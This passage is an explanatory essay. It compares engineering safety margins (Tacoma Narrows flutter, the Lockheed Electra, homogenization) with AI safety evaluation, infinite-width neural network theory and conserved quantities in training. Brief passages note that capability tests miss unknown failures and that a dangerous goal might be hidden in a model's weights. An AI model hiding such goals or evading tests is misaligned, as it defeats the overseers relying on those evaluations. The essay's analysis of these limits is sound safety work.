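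Suppose a developer has tested ten models and recorded how much each one's score rose over the next six months as people found better prompts and tools. The largest rise was 12 points on a 100-point test. The developer now strengthens its safeguards whenever a new model scores within 12 points of the threshold. If the new model is comparable to the earlier ten, the chance that its score will rise by more than 12 points is at most 1 in 11, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is a guarantee, though a weak one, and it requires no theory of how the model works. It uses the past accuracy that the EU Code mentions. To reach 1 in 1,000 by the same method, the developer would need records for 999 comparable models.

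The main objection to safety margins for AI is that they have no agreed unit and, in most cases, no known scatter. The 12-point buffer is measured in test scores, and nobody knows how many deaths or dollars of damage a point represents. The EU Code's margin also has to allow for safeguards that fail, but a developer can't add a 12-point test error to a 5% chance that a safeguard fails. Expected harm could combine the two in principle, if someone could estimate it well enough.

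I think this objection rules out using the buffer to claim that a model is safe, but not using it to claim that the model will stay below a threshold.

 The buffer also depends on having comparable predecessors, and the first model with a new kind of dangerous ability has none.

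## Tacoma Narrows and flutter: failures outside the accepted theory

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of 42 miles per hour (19 m/s). Its designer had followed the accepted theory, and the bridge had plenty of strength against a steady wind. It failed through flutter, which the theory left out. Flutter is an oscillation in which a structure's own motion draws energy from the air flowing past it.

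### Lighter decks

In a suspension bridge, cables slung between towers hold up the deck, and a girder or truss along the deck stiffens it. Engineers at first assumed that the cables keep their shape as traffic crosses, so the girder had to resist much of the bending. Deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published in 1888, dropped this assumption. It gives the bending moment in the girder as

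M = M₀ − hy − Hv.

Here M₀ is the moment the traffic would cause in a beam without cables, y is the sag of the cables at that point, and h is the extra horizontal pull the traffic puts on them. The last term was new. It describes how the total pull of the cables, H, resists the bending when the deck sinks by a further distance v. Most of H comes from the bridge's own weight, so in a long bridge this term is large and the girder can be slender.

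The girder of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did little to resist some kinds of bending. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015) lists the bridge's dimensions and cable tension and gives a formula for a nearly flat cable. Together, these imply that when half of the main span rose and the other half dipped, the girder supplied only about 1.5% of the resistance and the pull of the cables supplied the rest.

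The bridge's designer, Leon Moisseiff, had helped extend the theory to wind. According to PDHonline, which publishes courses for engineers, he and Frederick Lienhard calculated in a 1933 paper that the cables would take up to half the steady sideways pressure on the deck. A deck could therefore be narrow as well as shallow.

The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had proposed a conservative design with a truss 25 feet deep, but it cost more than the state could afford. The federal funding agency insisted that Moisseiff review the design and find something cheaper, according to *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, a page by the American Society of Civil Engineers. Moisseiff's design had solid plate girders 8 feet deep. The depth was 1/350 of the main span and the width 1/72, a ratio that *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, by the state's transportation department, calls unprecedented. The deck weighed less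 than 6,000 pounds per foot, against 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge in New York, according to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*.

### The collapse

In early May 1940, before the bridge opened, engineers noticed that the deck moved up and down in waves. According to WSDOT, Moisseiff admitted that two of his other new bridges did the same on a much smaller scale. The owners tried several ways of restraining the motion, but nobody thought the bridge unsafe.

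Griggs (2022) describes the bridge's last morning. The engineer F. B. Farquharson, who was studying the bridge for its owners, saw the deck rise and fall 38 times a minute, by about 3 feet from crest to trough. Shortly after 10 o'clock, the nine or ten waves along the span suddenly changed to two, and the deck began twisting, with one half of the span turning clockwise while the other turned anticlockwise. Each twist took five seconds, and the roadway tilted by as much as 45 degrees each way. At 11:02 a 600-foot section fell into the water, and nearly all the rest of the main span followed about six minutes later. The people on the bridge had crawled to safety, but a dog died.

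The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, found that the materials and workmanship were good, and that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered. They blamed the collapse on the bridge's extraordinary flexibility and its small capacity to absorb dynamic forces. They warned that a bridge stiff enough for static loads is not necessarily stiff enough for dynamic ones.

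The wind that morning was well within what a static calculation allows for. Wind pressure grows with the square of its speed, so a 100-mile-per-hour wind pushes nearly six times as hard as a 42-mile-per-hour wind.

### Flutter as negative damping

Friction drains energy from a plucked guitar string until the vibration dies away, which is called damping. Negative damping adds energy in every cycle, so the vibration grows. It makes a sound system howl when the microphone picks up the loudspeaker, and it lets a steady bow keep a violin string vibrating.

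On a bridge, the energy comes from the wind. A twisting deck changes the flow of air around it, and so changes the forces the air exerts. If the changed flow pushes the deck clockwise while it is already turning clockwise, the air adds energy to the motion. Half a cycle later, the force and the motion have both reversed, so the air adds energy again. This can happen in a perfectly steady wind, because the deck's own motion makes the force alternate.

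For small twists, the angle θ obeys

θ″ + 2(ζs + ζa)ωθ′ + ω²θ = 0,

where each prime means a rate of change, ω is 2π times the number of cycles per second, ζs is the damping from the structure and ζa is the damping from the air. If their sum is ζ, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before. A negative ζ therefore means exponential growth.

Suppose a bridge could withstand the steady push of a 50 m/s wind. Its structural damping is 0.5%, and each metre per second of wind reduces the total damping by 0.05 percentage points, so the total reaches zero at 10 m/s.

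| Wind speed | Total damping | Change in each swing | Steady push, as a share of what the bridge can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.25% | shrinks by 1.6% | 1% |
| 10 m/s | 0 | none | 4% |
| 15 m/s | −0.25% | grows by 1.6% | 9% |
| 19 m/s | −0.45% | grows by 2.9% | 14% |

In a 19 m/s wind, with each cycle lasting five seconds, a twist doubles in about two minutes. A twist of 1 degree would reach 45 degrees in about 11 minutes if the equation still held for such large angles. The steady push of the wind at that speed is only a seventh of what the bridge can bear.

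The straight-line relation between wind and damping is realistic. In wind-tunnel tests for the 1941 report, the damping of a model of the Tacoma deck changed from positive to negative at a critical wind speed. Green and Unruh report in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* that the damping kept falling beyond that point, roughly in proportion to wind speed.

### Why more static strength would not have helped

The bridge in the table has a safety factor of 25 against the steady push of a 10 m/s wind, yet it is on the edge of flutter at that speed. Doubling its static strength would let it withstand the steady push of a 71 m/s wind instead of 50 m/s, but the damping would still reach zero at 10 m/s because static strength doesn't appear in the equation. Either doubling the structural damping or using a deck shape that halves the effect of the air would raise the critical speed to 20 m/s.

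Stiffness matters too, and designers can confuse it with strength. For decks like Tacoma's, Green and Unruh report measurements that put the critical speed at about 3.6 to 4 times D/P, where D is the width of the deck and P is the time the deck takes to twist back and forth once. With a width of 12 metres and a period of 5 seconds, the critical speed is roughly 9 or 10 m/s. A deck that is stiffer in twisting has a shorter period and so a higher critical speed. Steel of twice the strength is no stiffer, so using it would have raised the safety factor without changing the critical speed. Extra steel in the right places would have helped, but a static calculation could not have shown the designer where to put it or how much to use.

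### The resonance account

Many textbooks have explained the collapse as resonance, in which regular pushes match a structure's natural rhythm, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) traces this explanation to a New York Times article published two days after the event. A famous textbook by David Halliday and Robert Resnick repeated it in the 1960s.

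Resonance requires regular pushes, which are usually attributed to vortex shedding, in which air flowing past a blunt object breaks into a regular train of eddies. But in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, eddies would have left the Tacoma deck about once a second, while the deck twisted once every five seconds. K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan argued against the resonance explanation in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1991. Scanlan's later review, *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002), summarized their alternative as a twisting oscillation that excites itself through its interaction with the wind.

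The two explanations have different consequences for a designer. Resonance is strongest at one wind speed and weakens on either side of it, so a bridge that survives that speed might be safe in a stronger wind. Flutter of the kind seen at Tacoma gets worse as the wind rises.

### What started the twisting

Negative damping explains how a small twist could grow, but not why the twisting began when it did. The deck had been moving up and down since about 6 that morning, in winds well above the critical speed for twisting, so something had apparently held the twisting back. Ammann and colleagues thought it reasonably certain that a metal band on the north cable slipped before the twisting began. Ties from this band had connected the cable to the deck at the middle of the span, where they made it harder for the two halves of the deck to twist in opposite directions.

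Researchers also disagree about how the wind added energy to the motion. In *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2000), the engineer Allan Larsen proposed that a large vortex forms at the deck's upwind edge each time the deck passes through the horizontal, then drifts across at about a quarter of the wind speed. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls on the deck. In a light wind the vortex crosses slowly and removes more energy from the twisting than it adds, but in a stronger wind it crosses within one cycle and adds energy. The deck's own motion sets the timing of these vortices, unlike that of the regular eddies in the resonance account. Green and Unruh found that Larsen's model gives the right critical wind speed but not the measured growth of negative damping in stronger winds.

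Arioli and Gazzola argue that the twisting began in the structure itself. They simulated the bridge without wind or damping and found that small vertical waves are stable, but waves above a certain size pass their energy into twisting. Whether twisting starts depends on the pattern of the waves as well as their size, which would explain why the bridge had survived larger vertical movements on earlier days.

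However, the deck may not have moved far enough to fit this theory. In the simulation, the patterns closest to those of 7 November became unstable when the deck moved through 3.3 to 3.8 metres between its highest and lowest points. Arioli and Gazzola put the observed movement at about 4 metres, but Griggs gives only 3 feet (0.9 metres). A model without wind also cannot explain why the twisting continued for an hour, since friction would have used up its energy. Arioli and Gazzola accept that the wind powered the vertical waves but leave its effect on the later twisting to future work.

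Designers did not have to wait for this dispute to end, because a deck with positive damping at every wind speed it meets would stop twisting no matter what started it.

### Measuring the missing forces

Deflection theory left out an effect that was itself macroscopic. It involved wind speed, the shape and stiffness of the deck, and how fast the deck twisted. Engineers found it in wind tunnels, without any knowledge of the atoms in the steel or the molecules in the air.

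For the 1941 report, Louis Dunn of the California Institute of Technology tested a section model, a short rigid piece of deck that could twist in the wind. The test showed whether a twist died away or grew. In the following decades, researchers turned such tests into a method of prediction. Engineers could calculate the forces on a thin aircraft wing from theory, but air separates from a blunt bridge deck in ways that nobody could calculate reliably. So in 1971 Scanlan and a student, John Tomko, measured coefficients called flutter derivatives, which relate the force on a deck to its motion. A full set for vertical, twisting and sideways motion has 18.

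Flutter derivatives are like a constitutive law, but for one shape of deck instead of one material. Engineers can use them to calculate how an entire bridge will respond. Scanlan cites two independent predictions for Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, then the world's longest suspension span, that came within 10% of the behaviour of a 1:100 model. He was less confident about extrapolating from models to real bridges. Air flows differently around a small model in a slow wind than around a full-size bridge, and engineers had mostly assumed, without checking, that the difference doesn't matter for decks with sharp edges.

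The record since the Tacoma Narrows collapse is good so far. Scanlan knew of no comparable collapse between 1940 and 2002, although many bridges had moved in the wind. Engineers still use deflection theory, but they analyze stability in wind separately. The replacement bridge at Tacoma, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the roadway that let air through.

### The Lockheed Electra

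Aircraft designers knew far more about flutter than bridge designers did, yet they missed one form of it. The Lockheed Electra, a four-propeller American airliner, entered service in January 1959. On 29 September one lost a wing over Texas, killing all 34 people on board. On 17 March 1960 another lost a wing over Indiana, killing 63.

The cause was whirl flutter. A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope, so a jolt makes it wobble in a circle. The wobble dies out if the engine mount is stiff, but if damage has weakened the mount, the wobble can grow by drawing energy from the airflow, and its frequency falls as it grows. On the Electra, the frequency could fall until it matched a natural frequency of the wing, which then shook until it broke. Engineers had described propeller whirl in 1938, but it had caused no trouble on earlier aircraft. Lockheed had shown that the Electra was free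 of flutter with its mounts intact. After the second crash, the authorities limited the aircraft's speed while Lockheed strengthened the mounts and wings, and the modified Electras flew for decades.

The current American rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.629, explicitly covers whirl. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft is free from flutter at every combination of speed and altitude up to 15% above its design dive speed. It must also consider specified failures, including the loss of any single part of the structure that supports an engine.

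So engineers can set a safety margin for flutter, as for any other danger, provided that they know about it and measure the margin in airspeed. The factor of 1.5 on a wing's strength can't replace this margin, because an oscillation that keeps growing will break a wing of any strength.

### Does success erode margins?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They concentrated on five episodes: the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and a group of steel box-girder bridges around 1970. In Brady's account, they concluded that the designers had provided the strength that accepted practice required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". An effect that was negligible in early bridges of each type became decisive as bridges of that type got larger. The engineer and historian Henry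 Petroski developed the argument, saying that each success makes engineers more confident and encourages them to trim what looks like excess, until they remove something that had been protecting against a danger they didn't know about.

Tacoma shows how growth can do this. If a bridge has little twisting stiffness of its own and its cables keep the same proportions, its period increases roughly with the square root of the span. Doubling the span without widening the deck therefore lowers the critical wind speed by about 30%. A designer who checks only static forces would not detect this drop.

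The history also supports the claim about trimming. Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, used deep trusses and diagonal stays to resist it. Later designers thought the stays redundant and left them out. The Tacoma collapse therefore involved lost knowledge as much as new behaviour. According to WSDOT, J. K. Finch of Columbia University reviewed the old failures four months after the collapse and concluded that engineers had forgotten them.

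The argument is weaker as a general law because some failures don't fit it, including one of the original five, the Tay Bridge. Petroski notes in American Scientist (2004) that none of its spans exceeded contemporary experience. Its engineer had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what may have struck it, and the president of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained. The Minneapolis highway bridge that fell in 2007 had connecting plates that were too thin, an ordinary mistake. Joachim Scheer, who wrote *Failed Bridges*, thought that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of the failures. According to the engineering blog happypontist (2010), he blamed possibilities that nobody had considered, which supports Sibly and Walker, but in the same book he also blamed plain rashness, which doesn't.

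A study of failures also leaves out the bold designs that worked. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly double the previous record. For three decades it had no stiffening truss, and its great weight kept it steady.

The best test of this pattern is a prediction Petroski made in 1993. Because the five episodes had come about 30 years apart, he suggested that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, where straight cables run directly from tower to deck. No such bridge collapsed. Petroski then proposed that two footbridges, one in Paris and one in London, continued the pattern. The London one, the Millennium Bridge, closed three days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed. The mechanism does fit, because people walking on a swaying deck push it in the direction it is already moving, as *Self-oscillation*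 (2011) explains. This is negative damping with pedestrians in place of wind. But neither bridge fell, and Petroski chose them after his forecast had failed.

The cable-stayed bridges may have survived because their engineers acted on warnings. In the 1990s, cables shook on several of them, including the Pont de Normandie in France, and the owners fitted dampers. The warnings at Tacoma were plainer, but the owners were still looking for a remedy when the bridge fell. The evidence supports a modest version of the argument, that success makes a hidden danger more likely to go unnoticed but does not make disaster inevitable or make it happen on a schedule.

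### AI systems larger than any before

AI developers also build beyond past experience, and they test each new system mainly for failures they already know about. Passing those tests by a wide margin gives no evidence about a failure nobody has thought to test for, and extrapolating a scaling law predicts only the quantity that researchers fitted. The Tacoma collapse is a reason to investigate odd behaviour while it is still harmless, as the bridge's bounce was in May 1940. Developers should also test for feedback, because an AI agent acts on the results of its own earlier actions and small errors could build on one another over a long task. A test made of separate questions would miss this, just as a static load test misses flutter. Bridge engineers can use known, though imperfect, rules to relate a wind-tunnel model to a full-sized bridge, but nobody has established a comparable rule for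 inferring the behaviour of a large neural network from that of a small one.

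## Scale separation and homogenization, in materials and in neural networks

Scale separation is a wide gap between the size of a system's details and the scale at which someone describes it. Where this gap exists, engineers can use homogenization, which treats a finely varied material as uniform. Similarly, many neural network theorists study an imaginary network of infinite size, hoping that a real one behaves in almost the same way.

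### How large a sample has to be

Geers, Kouznetsova and colleagues (2017), in *Homogenization Methods and Multiscale Modeling*, express scale separation as a relation between three lengths:

d < s ≪ D.

Here d is the size of the details, such as the stones in concrete, and D is the distance over which the deformation changes noticeably. The length s lies between them and is the size of the representative volume element, a piece of material large enough to be typical of the whole but small enough to count as a single point in the large-scale calculation. For concrete with 20-millimetre stones, a 150-millimetre cube might be suitable. The condition can fail even in a large structure. A dam may bend gradually over tens of metres, but near a sharp corner the deformation can change within a few centimetres, which is too short a distance for the condition to hold.

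Batterman and Green quote a stricter definition in *Steel and bone*, which Rodney Hill gave in 1963. The sample must contain enough stones or grains that its measured stiffness is the same whether the experimenter applies a uniform force or a uniform displacement to its surface.

### The right average

Suppose a bar consists of many thin layers of equal thickness, stacked along its length, with stiffnesses alternating between 1 and 9. If someone pulls on the ends with a stress of 9 units, every layer must carry the same stress for the forces to balance. The strain, or stretch per unit length, is 9 units in the soft layers and 1 in the stiff ones, so it averages 5 over the bar. The bar's stiffness is therefore 9/5, or 1.8, much lower than the layers' average stiffness of 5.

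This is the harmonic mean of the two values, 1/(½ × 1/1 + ½ × 1/9). *Multiscale Modelling and Inverse Problems* (2010) derives the same rule for any property k that varies periodically in one dimension: the effective value is 1 divided by the average of 1/k. According to *Distributional Inverse Homogenization* (2026), the rule also holds for layers in random order. A random bar has to be long enough for the rule to be accurate, though. If a coin toss decides each layer, the average of 1/k typically varies by 8% between bars of 100 layers and by 0.8% between bars of 10,000.

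Pulling the same material parallel to its layers stretches them all equally, and the stiffness is about 5. *Analytical And Numerical Approximation of Effective Diffusivities in The Cytoplasm of Biological Cells* (2010) gives the corresponding result for diffusion through a layered medium, with the plain average in two directions and the harmonic mean in the third. The right average therefore depends on how the parts are arranged.

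The arrangement can matter even more than this. If 30% of a block is copper and the rest is rubber, the block conducts electricity well when the copper forms continuous wires and hardly at all when it forms separate beads. Batterman and Green describe recording such structure by dropping a line of length r into the material at random many times and counting how often both ends land in the same substance. With 30% copper in a disordered mixture, the share falls from nearly 100% for very short lines to 58% (0.3² + 0.7²) for long ones. The length at which it levels off indicates how far the structure extends, and a representative sample must be larger than that.

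### Batterman's middle position

The philosopher Robert Batterman has used such cases to argue that continuum descriptions are neither independent of small-scale structure nor reducible to it. In *The Tyranny of Scales*, Batterman (2011) points out that attempts to model realistic materials from the atoms upwards have mostly failed, yet very different materials obey the same large-scale equations. For a solid that is equally elastic in all directions, these equations need only two measured coefficients. He looks for the explanation in structures of intermediate size, much larger than atoms but much smaller than a beam.

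The layered bar shows that the coefficients depend on that structure, since turning the layers changes the coefficient from 1.8 to 5. The case against reduction, as Batterman and Green point out, is that a model of steel as a regular lattice of iron and carbon atoms includes atomic details that make no difference to the beam and leaves out the voids, cracks and grain boundaries that do.

A reductionist can reply that these are missing only from a small patch of lattice. A crack is an arrangement of atoms, so a complete list of the roughly 3 × 10²⁷ atoms in the 6-metre steel beam described earlier would include every crack in it. This seems right, and it narrows Batterman's conclusion. Engineers are still justified in measuring stiffness directly, because nobody can make such a list or calculate with it, and someone who had it would still need to know which features to look for. Researchers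 do have the complete list of a neural network's parameters, but they lack an account of the intermediate structure that matters, the equivalent of the grains and voids.

### Where homogenization fails

A crack violates the condition on the three lengths, because the deformation changes sharply over a very short distance. Homogenization can therefore give a brittle part's stiffness but not its strength. TU Delft's *Key concepts* states that only unfractured rock samples can be homogenized, although engineers can sometimes treat a whole network of fractures as the fine structure of a larger region. Geers and colleagues write that modelling a growing crack requires including the small-scale movement explicitly in the large-scale model, without averaging it.

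In other systems there is no gap between scales because details of every size matter. Wilson (1982), in *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, contrasts smooth fluid flow, where the motions of atoms average out, with turbulence in the atmosphere, where eddies thousands of miles across break into smaller and smaller ones, down to a few millimetres. Simulating them all would take about 10²⁵ grid points.

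Water has the same problem at its critical point, at 218 atmospheres and 374°C, where the difference between liquid and steam disappears. Drops and bubbles of all sizes mix together, and the fluid turns milky because some of them are the right size to scatter light. A magnet's equivalent point is the temperature Tc above which it loses its magnetism. Just above Tc, atoms tend to point the same way as others within a distance called the correlation length, which grows as (T − Tc)^(−ν), with ν about 2/3. If the magnet cools from 1 degree above Tc to a thousandth of a degree above it, the correlation length grows a hundredfold. At Tc it is infinite, so no sample is large enough to be representative.

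Critical points still obey macroscopic laws, but simple averaging gives the wrong ones. The physicist Lev Landau assumed that only fluctuations of atomic size matter, which gives ν = 1/2 and a 32-fold growth in the correlation length. Wilson's method, the renormalization group, averages over the smallest fluctuations first, then over slightly larger ones, and so on up to the correlation length. Even the rough version in his lecture gives ν = 0.6, or a 63-fold growth. A system without scale separation may therefore have usable laws, but finding them takes a different and harder calculation.

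### Two limits for a wide network

Each neuron in a neural network computes one of the numbers in a layer. The width of a layer is how many neurons it has, and the depth of a network is how many layers it has. Theorists simplify a network by letting the width grow without limit, much as the gas laws describe a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. There are two ways to take this limit, and they give different results.

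Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from n = 10,000 neurons, divided by a fixed number. Before training, each contribution is +1 or −1 at random. Most cancel, leaving a sum of about √n, or 100, in either direction.

| | Lazy limit | Rich limit |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the sum by | √n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
| Typical size of the output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in each contribution that moves the output by 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
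| The same change as n grows without limit | shrinks to zero | stays at 1 |

In the lazy limit, each neuron hardly changes, yet the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Simon and colleagues explain that a straight-line approximation around the starting parameters θ₀ can then replace the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This makes training with a squared-error loss and small steps a solved problem, and theorists can predict the network's average error on new data. But in this limit the network's features, which are roughly the properties of the input that its internal neurons respond to, stay as the random starting values set them. Real networks usually learn new features, so the lazy theory often overestimates how many examples they need.

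In the rich limit, the larger divisor forces the neurons to change. Their features adapt to the data, and groups of neurons specialize in different features. Theorists no longer have a straight-line formula, but they can follow the distribution of all the neurons without tracking each one, as physicists follow the distribution of speeds in a gas.

The same contrast appears at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learned to imitate a three-neuron one. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the weights (the parameters that multiply a neuron's inputs) grew and clustered around the directions that the three-neuron network used. With the output multiplied by 30, the weights barely changed, although the loss still fell. Both runs used the same width, so width alone does not determine which of the two theories applies, just as the proportions of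 soft and stiff layers alone do not determine a bar's stiffness.

### Two limits for a deep network

Very deep networks are usually residual, which means that each layer adds a correction to a list of numbers passed on from the layer before. With many layers, theorists have to shrink the corrections to keep the total from growing too large.

If each layer of a 100-layer network makes a correction of size 1/100, corrections in the same direction add up to 1, while random ones mostly cancel. As the depth grows, the numbers change smoothly from layer to layer. If each correction is 1/√100, or 0.1, even random corrections add up to about 1, and in the limit the numbers wander like a speck of dust in water. Simon and colleagues report that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, reach qualitatively different solutions under these two rules. They add that nobody yet knows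 which limit is more important to study.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The best practical argument for these limits comes from a method called maximal update parameterization, or µP. Before training a network, developers must choose its learning rate and other settings, called hyperparameters. A poor choice wastes an expensive training run, and trying many values on a full-sized model costs too much. With the usual rules, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value that suits a small model can be too high for a large one.

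The method writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c,

where η₀ does not depend on the width. If c is −1 for some layer, for example, making the network 32 times wider divides that layer's learning rate by 32. Theorists worked out which exponents let a network keep learning features at infinite width without its numbers exploding. A developer can then find a good η₀ on a small, cheap network and use it for a big one. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues describe, researchers trained transformers of several widths on text from Wikipedia. Under µP the best η₀ was nearly the same for all of them.

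This is a rule for going from a small model to a large one, like the rules bridge engineers need when they test models in a wind tunnel. It predicts a good learning rate but not what the trained network will do. The theory also doesn't fully explain why the rule works, because it describes networks of infinite width, while developers train networks whose width is far smaller than the number of training examples.

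### The Discretization Hypothesis

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues named the belief behind this work the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Width and depth correspond to the grid, and the learning rate, batch size and amount of data may too.

Compound interest is a simple case of such an approximation. At 100% annual interest compounded n times a year, one dollar grows to (1 + 1/n)ⁿ dollars after a year. This is 2.594 for n = 10, 2.705 for n = 100 and 2.717 for n = 1,000, while continuous compounding gives 2.718. Each tenfold increase in n cuts the error about tenfold.

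If the hypothesis is right, being finite typically makes a network perform worse and is worthwhile only because it saves data, time, memory and computing power. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit from finite size that developers could not get in any other way. Such a benefit would be hard to demonstrate, because somebody would have to rule out every other way of getting it. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

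Even a proof would not be enough for a guarantee without an error bound. The interest calculation is useful because anyone can work out how far the result for 100 instalments is from the limit. The theorem on Hall conductance also bounds the error for a grid of any given size. An engineer would need such a bound for the quantity being guaranteed, in a network of a stated width and depth.

### Do trained networks have the necessary gap?

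In a material, "small" and "large" refer to distance. A neuron in a typical layer takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so there is no obvious distance between neurons, and any averaging has to come from their number. Wilson notes that Landau's simple averaging becomes correct above four dimensions, where each atom has more neighbours. Averaging may therefore work better in a wide layer, where each neuron has thousands. But these numbers are small by the standards of physics. An average over 10,000 independent neurons varies by about 1%, compared with one part in ten trillion for the pressure in the Norwich boiler. Training also makes the neurons depend on one another, so the true variation could be larger.

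The most direct evidence for a gap comes from studies of why µP works at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues cite work in which a few spectral statistics settle quickly as width increases and roughly determine the best hyperparameters. The spectrum of a matrix, such as the weights of one layer, lists how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. For these statistics, a network of moderate width is already close to an infinitely wide one.

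Depth can undo the averaging. In a plain network without residual connections, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by a random factor that typically differs from 1 by about 1/√width. Over many layers, these errors build up to roughly √(depth/width). At a width of 10,000, that is about 10% for 100 layers and 100% for 10,000 layers. The error vanishes at any depth if the width goes to infinity first, but grows without limit at any width if the depth goes to infinity first. The two limits therefore do not commute, and the behaviour of a real network depends on the ratio of its depth to its width. Residual networks can avoid this problem. Simon and colleagues report that their width and depth limits do commute when the layers are scaled sensibly.

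The amount of data raises the same difficulty. A network with infinitely many parameters can fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, so this limit doesn't reproduce the gradual improvement developers see as they enlarge real models. Theorists probably have to let data and parameters grow together, and the result can depend on the ratio between them.

Power laws are further evidence against a clean gap. Researchers have found heavy-tailed spectra in trained weight matrices, meaning that the values spread over a wide range with no typical size. Word frequencies in the training data are also heavy-tailed. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the law exactly, the 10 most common words would make up about 26% of a text, and the words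 ranked 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000 and 1,001 to 10,000 would each make up about 20%. As with eddies in the atmosphere, no cut-off separates the words that matter from a remainder that averages out.

These findings are compatible, because scale separation depends on the quantity as well as the system. A brittle bar has it for stiffness but not for strength, and a network may have it for the best learning rate but not for its knowledge of rare words. Large-scale laws can coexist with power laws, as they do at critical points, but the power laws suggest that a theorist can't assume that rare details average out.

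### From training to behaviour

The infinite limits mostly describe how training proceeds, while a safety guarantee is about what the trained network does. The exponents in µP are the same whether developers train a network to refuse dangerous requests or to answer them. Simon and colleagues accept that such a theory is too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. They treat the study of a model's capabilities and goals as a separate level, which they compare to psychology.

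The online post *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints* proposes a way to close this gap. It argues that nobody asks a bridge expert to model every particle, so safety researchers shouldn't need that level of detail either. In some disordered materials, distant atoms affect a given spot only through a smooth background. The author hopes for a similar theorem about language models, which might establish that the way a model completes one sentence is equivalent to its behaviour on similar sentences, apart from small and simple differences.

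Such a theorem would at least be about behaviour, though the author presents the idea as speculation and does not believe in the particular model sketched in the post. An attractive feature is that the theorem's assumptions would apply to the training data and not to the network's weights, where a dangerous goal might be hidden. But a commenter replied that the proof would probably have to assume scale separation, which is doubtful for text because of the power laws in language.

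## Conserved and one-way quantities in neural network training

Some quantities in neural network training stay constant, like energy in thermodynamics, and others change in only one direction, like the entropy of an isolated system. Gradient flow is an idealized form of training in which the parameters move continuously down the slope of the loss. During gradient flow, some combinations of parameters never change, and the loss never rises. However, the combinations that stay constant on every dataset describe how a network stores a function, not which function it computes.

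### The smallest case

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, begin with a network that has two parameters, f(x) = uvx. Only the product uv affects the output. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to uv, then the slope with respect to u is gv, and the slope with respect to v is gu. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = −gv and dv/dt = −gu,

so the rate of change of u² − v² is 2u(−gv) − 2v(−gu) = 0. The data and the loss enter only through g, which cancels. Whatever the network learns, u² − v² stays constant.

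Suppose two copies of this network train until uv = 3:

| Start (u, v) | u² − v² | End (u, v) | Function learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.37, 1.27) | 3x |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1.73, 1.73) | 3x |

Both copies now give the same output for every input, so testing them could not tell them apart. But training on new data would at first change the first copy's output 20% faster than the second's, because the product uv changes at a rate of −g(u² + v²), and u² + v² is 7.2 in the first copy and 6 in the second.

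Real training takes steps of a finite size. A step with learning rate η moves u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu, which multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g². In the training example used earlier, an input of 2 should give 6 and the loss is (2uv − 6)², so g is −24 at the start (2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step lowers u² − v² from 4 to 3.77, and by the end of training it is 3.61. With a learning rate of 0.001, it is 3.97 at the end. As long as ηg stays between −1 and 1, u² − v² can shrink towards zero but never grow, so with finite steps it is a one-way quantity instead of a conserved one.

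### Symmetries and conservation laws

Doubling u and halving v leaves the function uvx unchanged. A change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged is called a symmetry, and this one is continuous because any positive factor works in place of 2. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a frictionless mechanical system has a corresponding conserved quantity. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws of motion do not change over time. Her theorem does not apply directly to gradient flow, in which the parameters have no momentum and always move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

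Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived a similar result for gradient flow. They applied it to three symmetries that common network components create:

| Change that leaves the function alone | Where it occurs | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to a group of weights | Before a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | The sum of the weights |
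| Multiply a group of weights by a positive number | Before batch normalization, which rescales signals to a standard size | The sum of their squares |
| Multiply the weights into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number | Around a ReLU neuron, which passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero | The sum of squares of the weights in, minus that of the weights out |

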